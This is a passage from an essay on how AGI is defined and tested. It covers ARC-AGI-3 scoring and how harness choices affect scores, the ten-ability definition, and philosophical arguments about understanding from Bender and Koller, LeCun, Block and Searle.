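Some developers also seem to have produced part of the skill by training their systems on similar puzzles. The team that won the 2025 contest trained its system on a very large number of artificial puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a Gemini 3 model from Google whose written reasoning used the correct ARC colours for the digits in a grid, although the testers had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model's training data must have included such puzzles.

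Even a correct grid does not prove that a system has grasped the rule, so *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a solver can apply the rule it has inferred to closely related problems. That ability is closer to what Chollet meant by acquiring a skill.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores for Astra

The third set, released in March 2026, replaces still pictures with small games that human designers made by hand, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In one game, described in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the player has to rotate a container and pour paint to match a picture. A new player has to discover by trial and error that the container turns, that paint comes out, and that the picture is the goal.

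A score on ARC-AGI-3 measures how few actions an AI needs compared with a person, not the share of games it wins. Under the launch rules, described in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the testers divide the number of actions a person needed for each level by the number the AI needed, and square the result. If the person took 10 actions and the AI took 20, the AI gets 25 per cent for that level, and if it took 100 it gets 1 per cent. An AI that needs fewer actions than the person gets no extra credit, and later levels count for more. The person is the second-best of ten first-time players.

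Under this rule, no leading model reached 1 per cent in March. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.26 per cent. ARC Prize later revised the best result to about 0.5 per cent. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent, an oddly low score for a model that, by OpenAI's account, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

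OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official testing software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model had to work out the game again each time from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defended its standard set-up as the fairer basis for comparison.

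The foundation has since reported both kinds of result, so Astra has two scores. It scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, where it had only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 per cent on the harness that keeps the model's reasoning, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none", which is 34 points above its best result on the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On the standard harness, extra reasoning did not consistently help, since Astra scored 35.2 per cent with none and 17.5 per cent at the "low" setting. Astra could evidently work out the games, but on the standard harness it was held back by difficulty keeping track of what it had already worked out.

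TNW also warns against a widely shared comparison, which it had printed itself, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The two models ran on different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large increase for two months.

Some help from a harness does disqualify a result. In a test with Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with software people had written for it, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains nothing about any particular game. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. That is a reasonable requirement, but it isn't the rule Chollet proposed. The human players could remember their own thoughts, so a low score on the standard harness is not a failure at something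 ordinary people do easily.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra's moves with those of about 500 members of the public, using the median player who finished each level as the human baseline. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than that player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and acknowledges that it did not. The result is less impressive given its cost. The best run cost $18,817, which would be about $139 a game even if it had covered all 135 games in the technical report, while the human players received roughly $13 a game plus $5 for each one they finished.

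ARC Prize described Astra's result as "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was not claiming that Astra was an AGI, because the games are small, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal, unlike most things outside a game. By December 2026 a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 per cent with the adapter and 70.3 without, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2, according to Faisal. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

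### Ten abilities of an educated adult

Even well-made puzzles of a single kind test very little of what people can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, warns that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to cover the whole range of human abilities, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To decide what that includes, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

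Hendrycks and his co-authors take ten broad abilities from the theory and make each worth 10 per cent of the total score. They divide each ability into narrower ones. General knowledge, for instance, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2 per cent each. A system has to score 100 per cent to count as an AGI. The table shows the marks out of 10 that they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) for each ability.

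| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, and the definition gives no credit for going beyond the level of an educated adult, so the mathematical results of 2026 could not raise its successors' scores. Most of the missing 43 points are for things that people do without thinking of them as achievements, such as remembering the story of a film they saw last week.

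On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for the same two models. Their framework lists abilities with sample questions, and people must mark systems by hand with the best tests they can find. This makes it harder to train a system for the test, but two careful markers may disagree. The paper also states that the score does not measure economic value or predict automation, and that it leaves out physical skills such as movement and touch.

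The individual marks are more useful than the total, which can hide the lack of an ability that the definition treats as essential. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90 per cent, which sounds nearly human, but it could never learn a new colleague's name.

The framework is also meant to rule out "compensatory strategies", which are ways of passing a test without having the ability. This matters for Astra because software that saves a model's reasoning during a game gives it something like a working memory for as long as the game lasts. The ten-ability test requires a system to store new information from experience and still have it later, and a good ARC-AGI-3 score is not evidence of that.

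### Lists of what is missing

Researchers who doubt that current systems are AGIs often list missing abilities, and their lists overlap. In interviews, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency, and has complained that systems able to win olympiad medals still make mistakes in elementary mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, has for years pointed to invented facts, unreliable reasoning, the lack of a stable model of the world and poor performance on cases unlike the training data. He also has a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about a list of tasks. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists planning at several levels, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability, and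 claims that language models have made no progress on any of them.

That last claim is hard to maintain after Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. It explored games it had not been taught, worked out their aims, planned its moves and needed fewer attempts than most people. This is progress on planning, data efficiency and generalisation, at least within small worlds with fixed rules.

The evidence on continual learning is much weaker. A person who learns a game on Monday plays better on Friday and may carry some of that skill over to other games. The Provider Adapter keeps a record of Astra's reasoning, but the model's parameters don't change. Some ARC-AGI-2 contestants have gone further with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on each new puzzle's examples before the model answers. But the adjustment usually applies only to that puzzle, so learning doesn't accumulate from one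 puzzle to the next.

Reliability matters because errors compound over a long task. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never notices its mistakes will complete a 100-step task without error only about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent a step, it will succeed about 90 per cent of the time. People make mistakes more often than that, but they usually notice them. We can't infer from near-perfect scores in a game where the same action always has the same effect how a system would perform where actions can go wrong unexpectedly.

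These lists are most useful when each item comes with a test. "Continual learning" could mean keeping notes or changing parameters, and a critic who does not specify which can always say that a new system doesn't really have it.

### A test in the shape of a person

Chollet's rule, applied in reverse, would imply that humans lack general intelligence, because it will always be possible to write tasks that are easy for a computer and hard for people, such as multiplying two twenty-digit numbers in a second. A mind that developed differently from ours might be better than we are at almost everything and still fail some trivial task. Turing took a similar objection to his own game seriously.

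Parts of the ten-ability test seem open to this complaint, such as keeping a musical beat and moving a pointer quickly. A blind professor would lose most of the marks for visual processing and so would not reach 100 per cent, though nobody doubts that she has general intelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that their definition describes one familiar example of general intelligence, not every possible mind.

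Chollet has a better answer, which is that generality always means generality over some range of tasks, and that the human range is the one we understand and care about. If AGI means roughly human breadth, a system that fails at things most people can do has not reached it, however strange or powerful it is. The objection succeeds only against the claim that such a system is unintelligent or harmless.

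A more practical problem is deciding what counts as easy for ordinary people. ARC Prize says humans can solve every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, but it required only that at least two testers solve each one, out of the two to ten who tried. If each of ten testers has an even chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two succeed is about 99 per cent, so a puzzle that half the population cannot solve could easily meet the requirement. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, because the scoring rule compares every player with an unusually good one. Astra's 62.7 per cent is already higher than that, though it comes from a different set of games.

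### Moving the goalposts

In April 2026 Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented ARC-AGI-3 as a way to detect AGI. Five months later a model nearly reached the maximum score. The foundation declined to call the model an AGI and began discussing what the next test should measure. To many people this looked like the retreat Turing had predicted.

The record is more favourable to ARC Prize. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, as Chollet had said of the first test in 2024. He told Fast Company that a rapid rise in scores would mean real progress towards AGI, and the foundation did not retract that in September. The complaint applies better to the kind of test, since ARC-AGI-3 could show that a system was not an AGI but no score on it could show that a system was one. A series of such tests can go on indefinitely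 unless somebody says in advance what would end it.

Defenders of the series reply that a passed test may have been a bad test. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes how laboratories tuned their systems to beat the first ARC set. The reply is convincing when there is independent evidence of a shortcut, and there is some for ARC-AGI-3 too. The research group Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent, using offline software that its developers had built for the contest. Astra's result is better evidence of generality than Tufa Labs' because the same model also writes programs and attempts proofs, but it is weaker evidence than it seemed in September.

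Without such evidence, critics could use the same reply to dismiss any success by a machine. They should also ask why they expected the test to be hard. In this case, they wrongly expected machines to need far more attempts than people.

Chollet's rule has an end point, because at some stage nobody will be able to find another task that is easy for people but that machines fail. ARC-AGI-4 may not bring anyone closer to that point. Most people have never had a new idea of the kind that scientists or inventors are known for. If the new tasks demand such ideas, a system could fail them and still do everything an ordinary person can do. The test would then measure something interesting, but its tasks would no longer be easy for people.

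## The argument that next-token training rules out understanding

Critics who judge AI systems by their failures have to start looking again whenever a new model appears. Others think there is no need to look, because the way developers train a language model already shows that it cannot understand anything. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train a language model only to predict text.
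2. Predicting text needs only the statistics of word forms, meaning which words tend to occur with which others.
3. Understanding needs something more, namely a connection between words and the things or intentions that people use them to express.
4. Therefore a language model cannot understand, whatever it produces.

This argument doesn't show that next-token training rules out understanding. A student who could pass an exam by memorising old answers may still learn the subject, and a model that needs only statistics to predict the next token might still learn more than statistics. To show that it can't, critics have to establish that text cannot teach a model anything more, however well it learns.

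### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that next-token training rules out understanding. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth, its form. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. If a friend says that a photographer asked her to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that the photographer wanted her to pose with a hand inside her coat. A model's training text contains expressions but no intents, so training never provides a complete pair.

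They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps into the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A writes. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

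O does well while A makes small talk, because its replies only have to sound like B's. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to say "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O says that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she assumes that somebody on the other island has read her instructions and means the compliment. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O has no idea what she means and cannot help. A would discover the deception at this point if she survived.

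Bender and Koller make the same point with computer code. Suppose developers train a model on every Java program on GitHub, without showing it what any program does when it runs, and then ask it to run one. Bender and Koller admit that this test is "patently unfair", but say it is useful for that reason, because it shows which information the training data lacks. They argue that more text would not help. People constantly have new things to say, so an octopus that did not know what the messages meant would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

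### The parrot

The popular form of the argument came a year later. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, is mainly about the costs and risks of large models, including biased training data. It also describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without reference to meaning, and calls such a system a stochastic parrot. "Stochastic" means governed by chance.

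They also explain that the parrot is so convincing because, when we read, we automatically build a picture of the writer's beliefs and intentions, even when there is no writer. The coherence we find in a model's text therefore comes partly from our own interpretation, as A's satisfaction with O's compliment did.

Bender has kept to this position as the models have improved. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2026), she repeated the octopus argument and illustrated the claim that meaning is not in the text. In her example, A is wondering whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining, and B says yes. A concludes that B thinks she should take one, and B replies that he didn't say that. A can't tell from the words alone what B meant. In the same month, Bender discussed *The AI Con*, her 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, in El País'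 *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026). She said that language models only manipulate form and that there are only numbers behind their text. In November she told El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) that companies choose to strengthen the illusion by having chatbots write "I" when the system has no self.

Others now make a more modest claim. In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the parrot paper (not Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute), says the phrase was meant to name the mistake of inferring from language models' fluency that they are intelligent, because people associate the two. According to a note added to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay on the argument's many versions, she does not count whole AI systems as stochastic parrots. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) accept that improving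 models might work, but ask in what sense it would work and at whose cost.

Mitchell's warning that fluency is poor evidence of understanding is plausible, given how many judges ELIZA fooled. But it doesn't follow that a fluent system lacks understanding, and only the argument from next-token training is meant to show that.

### What training rewards and what it produces

A common reply is that a training objective does not determine the mechanism that meets it. In an exchange with Yann LeCun reported by The Decoder, Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, compared next-token training with evolution. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and this simple rule produced animals with eyes, language and mathematics. Brown thinks that reducing prediction error, a similarly simple rule, can also produce complex abilities at a large enough scale. As evidence, he cited models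 that solve olympiad problems absent from their training data.

Addition shows how this could happen. A model that has to predict the token after "4,713 + 2,958 =" could look the answer up in a table, but a table of all sums of two four-digit numbers needs 81 million entries, and most of those sums never appear in the training text. The method children learn at school needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Training doesn't specify which method the model uses, but the school method takes far less storage and works on sums the model has never seen.

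Bender and Koller claim that an octopus that had not learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. If no system can memorise that many, a system that keeps giving good replies to new messages must be doing something else, probably applying general rules, which weakens their claim.

The comparison with evolution shows that a simple objective can produce understanding, but not that next-token training has done so. Deep Blue, for example, met the simple objective of winning at chess without understanding much of anything. Evolution also had a source of information that next-token training lacks, because animals that misjudged a cliff or a predator died. Bender and Koller can reply that they already allow their octopus any mechanism, since they make it hyper-intelligent. They say it lacks information, and that no mechanism can supply it.

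### How much text says about the world

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, think text contains much more of the missing information than the octopus story suggests. In a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, Sutskever imagined a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the criminal. He said that to predict the next word well, a model has to follow the plot and work out who did it. In his view, text is a projection of the world that produced it, and a model that predicts text well enough has to learn about that world.

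Next-token training does reward a model for solving the mystery in a detective novel. With five suspects, a model that follows only the style of the prose might give each name a probability of 0.2, for a loss of about 1.61 on the culprit's name. A model that has worked out the answer might give the right name a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.11. But the name is a single word in a novel of perhaps 100,000, so solving the case lowers the average loss over the novel by only about 0.000015. The model might also get most of that benefit without solving the case, from a review that gives away the ending or from the convention that the culprit is the least likely suspect. Still, a large collection of text has many places where the next word depends on a fact or a calculation, such as worked sums and reported experimental results, and together they create a much stronger incentive.

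In a television interview the same year, Hinton made the same point about ordinary sentences, arguing that to predict the next word really accurately, you have to understand what came before it. He described a puzzle he had made up for GPT-4. A house has white, blue and yellow rooms, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone.

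Readers can supply the meaning of "Cool idea, great job!", but their interpretation can't make a wrong answer to Hinton's puzzle right. Nor can it make a proof pass in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. So the tendency to see a mind behind fluent text explains why people overrate chatbots, but not why chatbots get so many checkable answers right.

Bender and Koller can object that correct answers don't show that a model grasps meaning, since it may know that "coconut" goes with "heavy", "round" and "palm" and still be unable to pick out a coconut. That is a limitation of a system that has only received text. But A asked O only for advice in words, and somebody who had read a great deal about sticks, ropes and bears could have given her some. Today's chatbots readily give usable advice in reply to such questions. There is also some evidence that text itself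 carries part of the link between words and things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models trained separately on text and on images arrange concepts so similarly that simple linear formulas can convert one arrangement into the other, and presents this as a reply to the octopus argument.

Bender and Koller made one prediction that researchers could test almost immediately. They gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the words "Three plus five equals", and it produced seven, six, ten and five, along with a lot of nonsense. They argued that the sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. OpenAI had published GPT-3, a much larger model trained only in that way, some weeks before their paper appeared at a conference in July 2020. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time when given a few solved examples.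 Solved exercises, recipes that describe how the dish turns out, and accident reports all include their own answers, as printed sums do. A defender who treats arithmetic as a special case for that reason would have to make the same exception for these texts, and the more exceptions the defender makes, the less the octopus resembles a model that has read all of them.

### Training beyond prediction

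The first premise is also out of date, because the leading systems are trained with reinforcement learning as well as next-token prediction. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) says that the phrase "stochastic parrot" described the model produced by the prediction stage, and that today's systems are nothing like it.

By "language model", Bender and Koller meant a system trained only to predict strings of text, and they agreed that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from other kinds of data. For example, some programs on GitHub come with unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. They conceded that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Reinforcement learning on code, with a program as the scorer, seems to meet that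 condition. In another of their thought experiments, a model sees text and photographs with no connection between them and then has to say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. Systems such as Astra also receive pictures, and a model that reads a screen and clicks on the right button has plainly learned some connections between words and pictures.

Defenders can say that the extra training adds little. Bender points out in El Español that companies hire people to write dialogues and possible answers, which gives the model more human text to imitate. That describes the sample dialogues, but not the automatic scores, which the developers' software can give to answers that no person has written. Defenders could also say that a score only shows the model that 408 was a better answer than 398, not what 408 means. But Bender and Koller allowed that a learner might get the meaning of Java from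 a record of which outputs are correct, and a score carries much the same information.

Their argument therefore doesn't apply, on its own terms, to the systems that people now call AGI. Bender could still say that such a system has no communicative intent, because it isn't trying to tell anybody anything and no one inside it takes responsibility for the truth of what it writes. That may be right, but it is a claim about what kind of thing the system is, and the fact that the system was first trained to predict text does not establish it.

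### LeCun's error formula

LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, makes a different argument, which implies that language models will fail at things people can do. In slides for a New York University seminar, he wrote that language models that generate one token at a time are "doomed" and cannot be made factual, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

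His argument starts from the chance e that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If an answer has n tokens, the chance that the model gets to the end without leaving that set is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37 per cent of the time, as in the 100-step task, and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.004 per cent of the time. The chance of success halves roughly every 70 tokens. If better training cut e to 0.001, the chance would still halve every 700 tokens or so, and an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about 0.005 per cent of the time. According to *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese page that reproduces LeCun's posts, he says that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't change this.

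The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026) explains in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that it assumes the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recalls in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself by drifting back towards the truth.

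The result is very different if a model can recover from its errors. Suppose it goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each token, as before, but once wrong has a probability of 0.1 at each token of returning to the right track. After a few dozen tokens, the chance that it is on the right track settles at 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91 per cent, and stays there however long the answer gets. This is a reasonable description of reasoning in which only the final answer counts. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a post about the slides, notes that a model can write down a wrong answer while working through a problem and then revise it. The description is less suitable for a legal contract, where a mistake on page two does harm even if page ten is correct.

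An outside checker helps even more. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. Without a checker, the whole proof is right about 0.5 per cent of the time. If Lean rejects every invalid step and the model gets up to five independent attempts at each, a step fails only once in 100,000 cases and the whole proof succeeds about 99.95 per cent of the time. The true figure would be lower, because real attempts are not independent and a valid step may not help complete the proof. But the example shows why the formula is a poor guide to how a model performs with a checker.

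DeepSeek's near-perfect score on the Putnam problems is hard to reconcile with the formula at any ordinary error rate. If its 12 proofs ran to about 1,000 tokens each, a 50% chance of getting them all right would require no more than one unrecoverable error in about 17,000 tokens. Either errors had become very rare or the system was catching most of them, and either way a formula with a fixed e gives no useful limit.

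Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, later made a more careful version of the argument that doesn't assume errors are independent. Majumdar argues that every task has a maximum reliability that no model can exceed, set by how much information the available context gives about the right output. Generating an answer token by token lowers this maximum further, at a rate that depends on how strongly the tokens are correlated. This is a weaker claim than the original argument, though. If a question is ambiguous, a person with only the same context can't reliably give the intended answer either, so a limit of that kind doesn't separate machines from people.

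The formula is only part of LeCun's case. He grants that language models hold superhuman knowledge in the form of text, but says they lack a basic understanding of physical reality. By "understanding" he means something that shows in what a system can do, such as predicting what will happen when a cup slides off a table. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he called the idea that large language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models, which learn from video, sound, scientific measurements and other data besides text.

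### Whether the argument could show that a system is not an AGI

If Bender and Koller are right that no amount of text gives a model understanding in their sense, then some systems don't understand language. That doesn't show that those systems fall short of AGI, if AGI means roughly human breadth of ability. The critic also needs the premise that AGI requires understanding.

A definition of AGI can require understanding, but then a system could do every task a person can do and still not be an AGI, and no test of its abilities would reveal what was missing. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) makes a related criticism of the octopus test. If understanding means associating forms with communicative intents, then a system that deals only with forms fails by definition, and the test is unnecessary.

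The other option is to say that a system without understanding will sooner or later fail at something. Bender and Koller took this position in 2020, writing that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, likewise reads them as claiming that harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus. This prediction makes the argument relevant to AGI, but it also means that a model's successes count against it, including success with bears and arithmetic if a critic predicted failure there.

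Bender has mostly avoided such predictions in more recent statements. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) write that performing a task people associate with intelligence, even flawlessly, does not make a system "intelligent". On that view, a system's lack of intelligence need not affect anything it does, so the argument gives no reason to expect the system to do any job worse than a person.

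Bender also has an objection to AGI that doesn't depend on how models are trained. She told El País that good engineering starts with a specification of what to build, and that nobody can evaluate how good a system is at everything. Her objection gives equal reason to distrust both claims that AGI has arrived and confident claims that it hasn't.

If its assumptions held, LeCun's argument would count directly against calling a system an AGI, because a system that cannot finish long tasks lacks abilities that people have. But those assumptions would have to hold for the whole system that people use, including its checkers, notes and chances to try again. His point about physical reality is a serious objection under definitions that require an AGI to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, but a much weaker one under definitions that only require it to do what a person can do at a computer.

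## The case for asking how a result was produced

Some people think we should judge whether a system is intelligent by the process it goes through each time it answers a question, whatever the answer looks like and however developers trained the model. Teachers take a similar view when they ask pupils to show their working. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment in secondary-school mathematics. Pupils with unrestricted access to an AI tool solved more practice problems than their classmates, but after the researchers removed the tool they scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had it. Their practice answers had been better evidence of the tool's ability than of their own.

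### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He described a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

English has a finite number of words, so only a finite number of conversations are short enough to type in an hour. A large team of programmers goes through all of them and keeps those in which one speaker's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team keeps only what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, might say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each response from the interrogator, the machine finds the conversations that match the whole exchange so far, picks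 one and types the next sentence. It can do this for an hour on any subject. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance.

He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so the man's results don't measure his own ability.

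Block's machine, like the table of replies that Maudlin described, is far too big to build. Block estimates that there are some 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, but argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is fair, but people judging real systems have more reason to worry about smaller shortcuts. Block suggests that a modest store of conversations, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people in a Turing test.

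Another reply is to redefine intelligence as responding sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block points out that anyone who does this has accepted his point, because the new definition puts a condition on what happens inside the machine.

He does not say which processes make a system intelligent. He writes that his machine lacks a certain "richness", which may have to do with general methods of learning and solving problems. He doesn't think an intelligent system has to work as people do, and says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their minds worked differently. He also doesn't rule out that people could build an intelligent machine. A language model can't be storing all its replies in advance, but we can't tell from his argument whether what it does instead is rich enough.

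### The Chinese Room

A year earlier, another philosopher, John Searle (1980), had argued much more broadly in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that no program could be enough for understanding. He was responding to programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The programs could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says so.

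Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he returns answers. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and his answers in both languages look equally good to the people outside. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so it would not understand Chinese either.

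Most defenders of AI answer with what Searle calls the systems reply. They grant that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say that the whole system of man, rules, paper and stored symbols does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can reply that a man who runs a system in his head need not share its understanding. Searle thinks this assumes what they have to prove, but they can make the same complaint about his claim that nothing in the man understands if the man himself doesn't.

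The scale of the example also makes the intuition less trustworthy. Suppose the rules were those of a language model that needs a trillion multiplications for each token, which is plausible for a large model. If the man did one per second, he would take about 32,000 years to produce a single token. Searle could say that speed is irrelevant, and he may be right, but few people can have reliable intuitions about what such a process would amount to.

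Others propose putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replies that some of the symbols reaching the man would then come from the camera, and some that he sends out would move the legs, but he wouldn't know this. Searle goes further than Bender and Koller, who accept that data other than text might teach a system some meaning. He also denies that a program would understand Chinese if it simulated every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man could produce the same pattern of activity by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, and in Searle's view neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

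Searle thinks that brains understand because of what their physical parts can cause, and that a machine with the same causal powers would understand too. He leaves it to science to find out what those powers are and whether other materials could have them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his argument is directed more broadly at functionalism, the view that mental states consist in the causal roles they play, whatever they are made of. Block also has doubts about functionalism but does not go as far as Searle, and holds that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent.

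Searle's argument, like Bender's recent statements, gives no reason to expect a system to fail at anything, because he assumes that the Chinese room answers as well as a native speaker.

### Feser's reply and the problem of other people

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, applies this way of thinking to the *Nature* article by Chen et al. He objects that their evidence amounts to a Turing test, which cannot distinguish intelligence from a simulation of it. A miner who defines gold as "a yellow metal" can't use that definition to show that he has found gold, because pyrite would fit it too. In the same way, Feser says, a definition of intelligence as the ability to do cognitive tasks would fit a mere imitation. He instead defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from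 one proposition to another.

The usual answer is that we judge other people by their behaviour too. Searle called this the other minds reply, and said it misses the point because the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do. He gives a more useful answer elsewhere. We credit dogs and apes with mental states partly because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. So behaviour is only part of our evidence about other people, since we also know they are built as we are. This justifies more caution about a machine than about a stranger who says the same things, but it doesn't show that the machine lacks intelligence.

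The comparison with gold is also compatible with using behaviour as evidence. Pyrite looks like gold, but it has about a quarter of the density and shatters under a hammer, whereas gold flattens. Miners learned to tell the two apart by testing samples as well as looking at them. If a supposed imitation of intelligence differs from the real thing in a similar way, harder and more varied tests should find the difference.

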